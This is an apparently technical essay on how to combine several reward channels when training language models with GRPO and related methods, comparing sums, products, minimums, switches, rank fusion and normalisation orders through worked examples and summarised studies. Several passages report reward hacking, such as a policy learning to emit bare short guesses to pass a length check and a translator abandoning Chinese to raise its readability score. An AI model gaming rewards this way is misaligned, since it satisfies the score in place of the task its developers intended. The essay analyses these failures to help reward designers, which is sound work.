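For the four stories, the judge's scores are divided by 10, and the length check returns 1 for a story within the limit and 0 for one over it. The table uses weights of 0.9 for the judge and 0.1 for length.

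| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Length check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Advantage | 1.14 | 0.29 | −1.61 | 0.18 |
| **Product or minimum** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.97 | 1.30 | 0.65 | −0.97 |

Under the weighted sum, both overlong stories score above the group's mean of about 0.70, so the update reinforces them. At these weights, passing the length check adds only as much to the score as 1.1 points on the judge's ten-point scale. Matching the penalties of 2 and 3.5 points calculated earlier would require length weights of 0.17 and 0.26.

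A channel's weight also may not match its influence on training. Scaling each channel separately addresses this. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a version of this scaling because GRPO can give quite different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

### Products

Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one channel from making up for a zero on another:

$$f=\prod_k s_k.$$

When the channels are multiplied, an improvement on one counts in proportion to the product of the others, so better prose does not raise an overlong story's score. Only stories B and C end up above the mean.

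Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a product that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, its o3 model gave full details of a circuit for igniting fireworks in response to a neutral request, then refused a blunter request for the same details. The new reward scores the response itself:

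$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where the helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A response can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. When a full answer would be unsafe, the indirect route is the way to a high reward.

The formula is less strict about borderline violations. A response with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.6$ earns 0.54, slightly more than a completely safe one with $h=0.5$. A useless refusal ($h=0$, $s=1$) earns the same zero as a helpful answer that seriously violates the policy. Without the credit for indirect helpfulness, the product would therefore not reward refusing over seriously violating the policy.

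OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with the new method and one to refuse. Outside reviewers compared them on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new model's responses safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. An automated grader found slightly more violations from the new model on malicious requests in the illicit category, though Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues think these were mostly low in severity. Because the two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and neither used a weighted sum of $h$ and $s$, the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

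A product can also control length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ the group's average length and $\alpha$ the strength of the effect. If a developer adds a brevity score instead, a short wrong answer collects the whole of it. Under multiplication, a wrong answer worth 0 stays at 0, and brevity matters more as the task reward rises. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried additive length terms, responses shortened quickly and the task reward fell at every weight they tested. With their full method, a model scored 44.0 percent on AIME 2024 using 8,760 tokens per answer, compared with 41.0 percent and 12,885 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The full method also calibrates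 $\alpha$ to avoid penalising the best responses too heavily, so the multiplication may not deserve all the credit.

### Geometric means

Multiplying many scores produces very small numbers, because ten scores of 0.9 have a product of only 0.35. A geometric mean, the $m$-th root of the product of $m$ scores, keeps the result on the original scale. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use one to train the model that writes search answers on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. They worried that under a weighted sum the policy would exploit easy signals such as length at the expense of factual consistency. Their reward is

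$$R=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^{1/m}\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j s'_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The scores $s_i$ cover requirements such as factual grounding, logical consistency and format. The scores $s'_j$ cover qualities such as conciseness and variety, and a high score on one of these can offset a low score on another in their weighted average.

The small constant $\delta$ limits how sharply the reward changes when a score is near zero. If a response is perfect on two of three requirements, then without $\delta$, raising the third score from 0 to 0.01 would lift the geometric mean from 0 to 0.22, so a tiny error by the judge could change the reward considerably. But $\delta$ also weakens the veto. If $\delta$ is 0.01, a response that completely fails one requirement out of three keeps 21 percent of its reward, and one that fails one out of ten keeps 63 percent. Wu and colleagues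 describe these requirements as non-negotiable, but failing one reduces the reward less as the number of requirements grows.

In a live test, the share of "valid consumption" rose by 1.03 percent and repeat searches fell by 2.81 percent compared with the system already in use. The test compared entire systems, so it is unclear how much the fusion rule contributed.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules on several properties at once, also uses a geometric mean and justifies it as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation can be loose. For scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.52, which is much closer to the ordinary average of 0.70 than to the minimum of 0.10.

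### Minimums

The minimum, $f=\min_k s_k$, rewards improvement only on the lowest channel. If one score is a check that returns 0 or 1 and the other lies between 0 and 1, the minimum equals the product, as in the four stories. They differ when both scores are graded. Suppose one response scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two channels and another scores 0.6 on both. An equal-weight average ranks the uneven response higher, 0.65 to 0.60. The product is 0.36 for both, and the minimum is higher for the even response, 0.6 to 0.4.

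The minimum uses only the worst score, so it discards most of the available information. Even a large improvement on another channel doesn't raise the reward until the lowest channel improves too. The rule also depends on the channels having comparable scales. If a strict judge rarely gives more than 0.5 and a lenient one rarely gives less than 0.7, the reward is almost always the strict judge's score.

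A policy rewarded only for succeeding on every channel may find an unwanted way to do so. Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the minimum of two pass-or-fail channels, one for correct mathematical answers and one for responses under 200 tokens. A correct answer of 300 tokens gets the same reward as a wrong one. The base model gave short, correct answers only 0.6 percent of the time. Training led it to write a bare guess of about nine tokens, which was right 12.5 percent of the time. The trained policy solved 14 percent of test problems within four attempts, compared with 48 percent for a policy trained on correctness alone.

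The policy trained to maximise the minimum learned to guess, even though another policy in the same study would have earned a higher minimum. That other policy was trained with Trust-Anchored Gating, which gives partial credit for a correct long answer and more for a correct short one, and it produced short, correct answers 16.4 percent of the time. Multiplying the scores would have created the same problem, because the product of two pass-or-fail scores equals their minimum.

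### A soft "and" from two reward models

Reward models are hard to multiply because their scores can be negative and have no natural zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by converting each score to a probability. They call a response good on channel $i$ if people would prefer it to a reference response with score $r_i^{\text{ref}}$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$. If the judgements on different channels are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Taking the logarithm gives the reward:

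$$u=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. When training maximises average reward minus $\gamma$ times the KL divergence, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{u/\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1$ and this choice of $u$, this factor is the probability that the response is good on every channel.

In a two-channel example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, one response would beat the reference 90 percent of the time on both channels, while another would win 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Summing the raw reward-model scores gives both responses about 4.39, because the second response's high score makes up for its poor one. The probabilities of being good on both channels are $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and $0.45\times0.99\approx0.45$, so the new reward favours the consistent response by a factor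 of about 1.8.

One more point on channel $i$ adds roughly $1-\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$ to the combined score, which is the probability that the reference would still win. The gain is therefore almost a full point for a response far below the reference and almost zero for one far above it. A high score on one channel can still partly make up for a low score on another. A response that matches the reference on both channels has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of being good on both, and so does a response that is certain to win on one channel and has a 25 percent chance on the other. If the chance on the second channel is below 25 percent, no score on the first can raise the combined chance to 0.25.

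They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The new reward produced a higher win rate than the weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. When the policy moved far from the original model, the weighted sum's win rate declined and the gap widened.

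Part of the gain may come from limiting the reward for very high scores, which also helped when there was only one reward model. But the method also did better in a test that generated up to 191 responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Reward hacking is less likely there because every response comes from the original model, so the soft "and" probably also helped. However, the evaluation favours the method because it measures success on both channels, which is what the new reward targets. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training, and may share their biases.

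The product assumes that the channels are independent, which is doubtful for some pairs. If the same detail makes an answer both helpful and harmful, the two judgements are linked, and the product misstates the chance that the answer is good on both. The choice of reference score also matters. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward, because a reward model's zero means something different for each prompt.

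### Switches and priority orders

A switch uses one channel at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight chat models, describes a switch between a safety reward model $R_s$ and a helpfulness reward model $R_h$:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s, & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta's developers tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On those prompts, the reward depended only on safety, so a vague refusal could score as high as a careful, informative answer. On other prompts, safety stopped affecting the reward once the safety score reached 0.15, so a response with a safety score of 0.16 got the same reward as an equally helpful one at 0.99.

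On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of all unsafe responses. The other 45 percent would have received the helpfulness score unless their prompts carried a tag.

The switch can also give a safer response a lower score when the safety score crosses the threshold. For example, if an unhelpful response to an untagged prompt has $R_h=0.05$ and a safety score of 0.14, the switch returns 0.14. If the safety score rises to 0.16, the switch returns 0.05. This can only happen when helpfulness is below 0.15, and a policy that can write a useful answer can score higher by doing so. Meta didn't report any such behaviour. A developer can still avoid the problem by scoring every response that fails the safety condition below every response that passes it.

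After the switch, Meta converted the scores from the 0-to-1 range back to an unbounded scale and standardised them. *Llama 2* explains that this made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

A priority order, or lexicographic order, compares responses on the primary channel and uses the auxiliary channel only to break ties. If length has priority, the four stories rank B, C, A, D. If the judge has priority, they rank A, D, B, C, and the length check has no effect because the judge gave each story a different score. The rule is most useful when the primary channel has only a few possible values. A developer could create ties in a finely graded channel by rounding its scores into bands.

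When correctness and brevity are both scored pass or fail, any weighted sum with the larger weight on correctness is already a priority order, ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1 to a short correct answer, 0.9 to a long correct one, 0.1 to a short wrong one and 0 to a long wrong one. That order didn't protect correctness in Li, Woo and colleagues' brevity experiment, where Qwen3-1.7B trained with those weights solved only 20 percent of problems within four attempts. When every answer in a group is wrong, short ones still score 0.1 more than long ones, and GRPO scales that gap up to a full-sized advantage. A gate on correctness avoids this by giving every wrong answer zero.

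### Gates on negative scores

Multiplying a reward by a factor between 0 and 1 lowers it only if the reward is positive. Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. They present multiplication as suitable for arbitrary reward scales, but their analysis assumes task rewards between 0 and 1. If a wrong answer earned −1, then with $\alpha=1$ a wrong answer of average length would score −0.5 and one three times as long would score −0.25, so the formula would reward padding.

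The reward in the game generator CreativeGame can be negative. Ma and colleagues add seven weighted terms and then apply two gates. If a game scores below 0.6 on a playability check, they multiply the total by 0.25, and if it fails its runtime test, they multiply the total by 0.5. They call the first gate soft and the second hard, although the soft gate shrinks the total more. The table applies the formula to two invented games.

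| Term | Weight | Promising game | Broken copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned game mechanics present | +0.20 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Structural change to the mechanics | +0.25 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Novelty of the mechanics | +0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language model's creativity rating | +0.15 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Runtime score | +0.10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for purely cosmetic change | −0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty for missing core features | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
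| **Total before the gates** | | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| After failing the runtime test (× 0.5) | | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| After failing the playability check (× 0.25) | | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| After failing both (× 0.125) | | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The gates work as intended for the promising game, cutting its reward from 0.59 to 0.07, but failing both checks raises the broken copy's reward from −0.21 to −0.03. The total can fall to −0.25 and is most likely to be negative for games that lack core features, which are also likely to fail the checks.

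Ma and colleagues don't report a case like this, and a game's total is negative only when its scores on the positive terms are very low. They also use the reward to update a value stored with each of the system's memories, not to train a policy. The system uses those values to choose which memories to retrieve. Each new value is 70 percent of the old value plus 30 percent of the reward. A memory that starts at zero would fall to −0.06 after a reward of −0.21, but only to −0.01 after a reward of −0.03. The system would therefore be slightly more likely to reuse the experience from the game that failed its checks.

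One repair is to apply the gate's factor $g$ only to positive totals:

$$R'=g\cdot\max(R,0)+\min(R,0).$$

Failing a check then never raises the reward, but it doesn't lower a negative reward either. Another option is to add 0.25 to every total before applying the gates, so that the lowest possible total is zero. Adding a constant before multiplying can change which response scores highest, unlike adding one to a weighted sum.

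### Balanced outcomes that no weights can select

Even with carefully chosen weights, a sum cannot reach some compromises. On a plot of every achievable response's scores on two channels, the frontier is the outer edge, where raising one score means lowering the other.

Suppose the frontier is the curve

$$\sqrt{s_1}+\sqrt{s_2}=1,$$

which bends inwards towards the origin. Its ends are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its balanced point is (0.25, 0.25). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the ends score $w$ and $1-w$, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. The balanced point always scores 0.25, so it loses whatever the weights are. Changing the weights only determines which extreme wins.

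This happens because all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum moves that line outwards until it last touches the frontier. If the frontier bends inwards, the balanced point lies inside the line joining the two ends, so the moving line passes it before reaching at least one of them. The last contact can be in the middle when the frontier bends outwards. On a quarter circle, for example, the balanced point is about (0.71, 0.71), and with equal weights it scores 0.71, while each end scores 0.5.

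A product or a minimum can select the balanced point on the inward-bending curve. The product is 0.0625 and the minimum is 0.25 at that point, and both are zero at the ends of the curve.

One objection is that a policy can vary its responses. If it produced each extreme half the time, its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), better on both channels than the balanced point. That would be fine if only the averages mattered, but a reader who wants a good story of the right length gets none when half the stories are brilliant but too long and the other half are dull but the right length. A product or minimum calculated for each response gives every story in that mixture zero, while a weighted sum gives the mixture a higher average reward than the balanced point.

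The frontier's shape depends on the task, and developers rarely know it in advance. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that policies trained on weighted sums often scored much higher on one channel than on the other, while the soft "and" produced more balanced scores. An inward-bending frontier would produce this pattern, but they did not measure the frontier's shape.

### Fusion by rank

Another approach is to discard the scores and merge only the rankings. Search engines have a similar problem, since two retrieval methods may score documents on unrelated scales. In *Reciprocal Rank Fusion Outperforms Condorcet and Individual Rank Learning Methods* (2009), Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher proposed giving each document $y$ the score

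$$f(y)=\sum_k\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_k(y)},$$

where $\text{rank}_k(y)$ is its place in list $k$. The constant 60 keeps a single first place from dominating. In a GRPO group of 16 responses, first place on a channel is worth only 25 percent more than last, so the rule behaves much like adding up the places.

Rank fusion is unaffected by a channel's units or zero point, which makes it easy to combine a reward model with a rule check. But it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A lead of 0.01 from a noisy judge counts as much as a lead of four points, and a serious rule violation may lower a response by only a few places.

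In the four-story example, tied stories share their average place. The judge ranks A first, D second, B third and C fourth. On length, B and C share place 1.5, and A and D share place 3.5. The totals are 0.03214 for A, 0.03213 for B, 0.03189 for C and 0.03188 for D. Story A narrowly wins despite being over the limit, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.03, compared with 0.97 for B.

Removing story D and ranking the remaining three again gives B a total of 0.03239 and A a total of 0.03227, so B wins, even though neither story has changed and both channels give them the same raw scores as before. Under GRPO, the preference between two responses can therefore depend on what else the policy generated.

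### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. His theorem concerns rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Applied to channels, it considers four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every channel ranks one response above another, so does the overall ranking.
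- The overall order of two responses depends only on how the channels rank those two.
- No single channel always decides the order, whatever the others say.

No rule can satisfy all four. Reciprocal rank fusion breaks the condition about pairs, as the removal of story D shows.

Some ways of combining channels can still be reasonable despite the theorem. A priority order satisfies every condition except the ban on a deciding channel. That ban makes sense in an election, where voters have equal claims, but a developer may well want correctness to overrule brevity. The theorem also requires the rule to handle every possible ranking. If all the channels are pass-or-fail checks, counting the passes meets the other three conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a rubric of yes-or-no criteria.

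Weighted sums and products fall outside the theorem because they use scores, which show how large each difference is. However, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores doesn't remove the impossibility if each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, because a one-point gain on one channel then can't be compared with a one-point gain on another. A developer who chooses weights makes that comparison by hand.

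## Scale and normalisation: how much each score really counts

A channel's weight sets how much each point counts, but only score differences between responses in a group affect training. If a judge gives every story in a group a 7, its score has no effect on that group's update, whether its weight is 0.1 or 100. A channel's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores within the group.

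### Effective weight

Let $z_k$ be a response's score on channel $k$ in standard units, meaning its distance from the group's mean divided by the channel's standard deviation $\sigma_k$. When the reward is a weighted sum, GRPO's advantage works out as

$$A=\sum_k \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_f}\,z_k,$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the sum. The product $w_k\sigma_k$ is the channel's *effective weight*. Suppose that a developer gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, both pass or fail, and that half of a group of 16 answers are short enough.

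| Correct answers in the group | Effective weight of correctness | Effective weight of brevity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | brevity alone |

Every row uses the same stated weights. Effective weights also change during training. Once a policy passes its format check almost every time, the check's scores vary less and so have less effect on training, even though its stated weight is the same.

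Correlation between channels complicates this further. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely each channel's score tracks the advantage. For two channels with effective weights $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, their formula becomes

$$\text{corr}(s_1,A)=\frac{a+\rho b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2\rho ab}}.$$

In a simulation of two unrelated channels with spreads of 1 and 5, the channel with the smaller spread had a negligible effect on the advantage. The table also shows results for two other values of the correlation $\rho$, with the same spreads.

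| Correlation between the channels | Weaker channel with the advantage | Stronger channel with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 |

In the last row, responses that do well on the weaker channel tend to get lower advantages, even though that channel's weight is positive. This happens whenever $\rho$ is below $-a/b$.

The same thing happens with the four stories. The standard deviation is 1.48 for the judge's scores out of ten and 0.5 for the length check. The two scores have a correlation of −0.85 because the judge gave the overlong stories higher scores. With a weight of 1 on each, the length check has a correlation of −0.69 with the advantage. A story gets a full point for keeping to the limit, but on balance the update favours stories that break it. The length check would need a weight above 2.5 for its correlation with the advantage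 to be positive.

### Adding first or standardising first

GRPO adds the channels and then standardises the total. MO-GRPO and GDPO reverse the order:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_{k,i}-\text{mean}(s_k)}{\sigma_k}.$$

MO-GRPO sets every $w_k$ to 1. GDPO, which Nvidia published in January 2026, allows other weights. It then standardises the weighted sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of channels. Without this second standardisation, some of Nvidia's runs failed to converge.

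Multiplying a channel's scores by ten or adding 100 to them no longer changes anything. This helps with reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. With two equally weighted channels, both have the same correlation with the advantage, $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the channels. This is 0.71 for uncorrelated channels and 0.28 for the four stories, so the length check's correlation with the advantage is now positive, as intended, but weak.

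The same formula shows that strongly opposed channels nearly cancel. Ichihara and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a score for staying close to a reference length. Under MO-GRPO, the Qwen model's reward-model score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. Under GRPO, they went to 5.81 and 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the right outcome when two goals conflict and both matter, but a run that taught the policy very little would produce similar results.

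### The collapse example

*GDPO* makes a different argument for standardising first. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the advantage of the better response, and the other response's advantage is the negative of that.

| Totals of the two responses | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
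| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$, as in the earlier examples, would give 1 instead of 0.71 and 2 instead of 1.41.) GRPO gives all three cases the same advantages. Nvidia's researchers argue that a response that wins on both rewards should get a larger advantage than one that wins on a single reward, and standardising each reward before adding them achieves this.

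The paper's second example doesn't work. Two responses pass only the first check and a third passes only the second, so each totals 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would not. But each response's score on the second check is 1 minus its score on the first, so the two standardised scores are opposites and cancel under equal weights. GDPO's advantages are non-zero only if the weights differ.

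Having more distinct advantage values isn't obviously better. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the competing responses held fixed, GRPO's advantage depends only on the total of a response's scores, and presents this as a defect. But a developer who adds two scores has decided that a point on one is worth a point on the other, so it follows that equal totals are treated alike. The better argument for standardising each score before adding them is that it stops differences in spread from changing the weights unnoticed.

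### What Nvidia measured

Nvidia compared the two orders on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls (−3 to 3) and one for format (0 or 1). Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

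The second task rewarded correct mathematical answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

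GDPO beats GRPO in every row, though all six trained models are less accurate on AIME than they were before training. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and one was a tie. The paper's claim of consistent gains in accuracy is therefore too strong, but GDPO did produce fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons.

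The third task was programming. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When Nvidia added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long.

Nvidia also tested whether a developer can control the result by changing the reward weights. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by no more than 1.3 points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Nvidia attributes this to length being much easier to learn than mathematics. In its runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

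Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than lowering its weight. With this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 percent on AIME under GDPO, above its starting score, and 12.3 percent of its responses exceeded the length limit. Under GRPO with the same gate, it scored 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of its responses exceeded the limit. Once the gate was in place, lowering the length weight also had the expected effect, as more responses exceeded the limit with each reduction.

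### Translations that stopped being translations

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability model works across languages and was not designed to check which language a text was in. Before training, 14.7 percent of the outputs were not in Chinese. This rose to 68.7 percent after GRPO, because the policy had learned to raise its readability score by abandoning the target language. With MO-GRPO, it fell to 5.6 percent. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the shared standard deviation did not help (70.7 percent), because this leaves the ratio between the two rewards unchanged.

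The researchers then fixed the readability reward by adding a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language. Non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2 percent under GRPO and 0.6 percent under MO-GRPO. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GRPO's translations were preferred to the original model's 33 percent of the time before the fix and 71.5 percent after it. MO-GRPO's rate rose only from 71.7 to 74.0 percent. Normalising each reward before summing them, as MO-GRPO does, prevented most of the damage from the faulty reward but made little difference once that reward was fixed.

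In another test, on English-to-Japanese translation, they estimated each channel's mean and standard deviation once, from older data, and kept those values fixed. This worked almost as well as rescaling every group, so they suggest that a reasonable scale matters more than per-group standardisation. But statistics from one dataset may not suit another.

### Equal scale is not priority

Standardising the judge's scores and the length check separately, then adding them with equal weights, gives the four stories these advantages:

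| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, standardised | 1.18 | −0.17 | −1.52 | 0.51 |
| Length check, standardised | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Advantage** | 0.18 | 0.83 | −0.52 | −0.49 |

Story B now comes first by a wide margin, and D falls below zero. But the update still reinforces story A, which is over the word limit. Equal weights on standardised channels make the word limit and the quality of the prose count equally, and A's prose is good enough to make up for its length. A developer who wants the limit to be binding has to enforce it another way, for example with a gate.

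In the judge's units, this method deducts $\sigma_{\text{judge}}/\sigma_{\text{length}}=1.48/0.5=2.96$ points for breaking the limit, less than the 3.5 points needed to push story A below the mean. The deduction also depends on the rest of the group. Without story D, only one story in three breaks the limit, the deduction rises to 3.46 points, and A's advantage drops to −0.19, although A's text and scores have not changed.

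The rarer a violation is within a group, the larger its penalty after standardisation. If one response in a group of 16 is too long, it scores −3.87 on the standardised length channel, or about −1.9 at half weight. A correct answer in a group where half are correct gains only 1. This may partly explain why halving the length weight had so little effect in Nvidia's GDPO runs.

### When only one channel varies

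GRPO can also erase a weight altogether. If every response in a group gets the same score on all channels but one, each reward has the form $c+w s_i$, where $c$ is a constant. The mean is $c+w\bar s$ and the standard deviation is $w\sigma$, so

$$A_i=\frac{(c+ws_i)-(c+w\bar s)}{w\sigma}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma},$$

and $w$ has disappeared. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, exactly as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 do. The same scaling left correctness unprotected in Li, Woo and colleagues' brevity experiment when every answer in a group was wrong.

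Such groups are common on hard problems. With 16 answers per group, a policy that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will get every answer wrong in 44 percent of groups. If it solves the problem 1 percent of the time, that rises to 85 percent.

GDPO applies its weights after standardising. With a brevity weight of 0.1, if all four answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 0.17 before the batch-wide step. That step divides every group's advantages by the same number, so the short answer's advantage stays small compared with those in groups where correctness varies. If correctness didn't vary in any group in the batch, the step would cancel the brevity weight. Subtracting the mean without dividing by anything also preserves the weight, and gives the short answer an advantage of 0.075.

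### Scaling up noise

GDPO keeps each channel's stated weight but discards the size of the score differences within it. If a judge scores four stories 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the extra tenth of a point counts as much as the full point in the earlier example of 7, 7, 7 and 8, even if it is due to chance. Under GRPO, larger variation in other channels could have made that tenth of a point negligible.

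*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how reasoning deteriorates in agents trained by reinforcement learning, derives a lower bound on the noise in the estimated update when a single reward is divided by its standard deviation. The bound is proportional to 1 over the reward's variance, so it rises a hundredfold if the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05, other things being equal. Standardising every channel separately exposes the update to this noise whenever any one channel is nearly constant.

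Implementations usually add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, rely on it to stabilise a channel that barely varies, such as a format check that nearly every response passes. When the spread is exactly zero, the constant makes the result zero instead of an error. But the judge's four scores have a standard deviation of 0.043, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 would shrink their advantages by only about 0.2 percent.

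Chen and colleagues also point out that adding the channels before normalising can amplify noise. When channels are negatively correlated, they offset one another in the total, so its standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. If two channels have equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.95, the total's standard deviation is less than a third of either channel's. In their experiments on questions about images, GDPO was about 2 percent more accurate than GRPO on average.

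### Independent tests of the order

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without an answer key, using two rewards. One measures how many of the sampled answers agree with a given answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measures how confident the policy is in each token it writes, on a different scale. The runs compared differ only in whether the rewards are standardised before or after they are added. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0 percent with standardising first and 69.4 percent with adding first. By step 280, it had fallen to 67.2 percent with standardising first and 46.5 percent with adding first.

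Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each channel drove the update. When they added the channels before standardising, the confidence channel's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement channel's, despite equal stated weights. When they standardised first, the two gradients were similar in size. They ran each version only once, but a 20-point gap with a measured cause is fairly persuasive. Because the channels started on very different scales, a sensible fixed weight might have closed much of the gap, but they did not test one.

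Ye and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images. Their three channels scored the accuracy of a caption's claims, its coverage of a reference caption, and the quality of its language. In the table, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful a caption is for answering questions, and CapArena compares captions by preference.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Mean length |
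|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Standardise, then add | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Add, then standardise | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Adding the channels before normalising them left the model worse than it was before training. All three channels already ran from 0 to 1 and had equal weights, so giving channels the same range is evidently not enough to balance them. Ye and colleagues attribute the result to GRPO losing fine distinctions between rewards. The short captions suggest a simpler possibility, that the policy avoided false claims by making fewer claims overall, as it did in another of their runs when they removed the limits on length.

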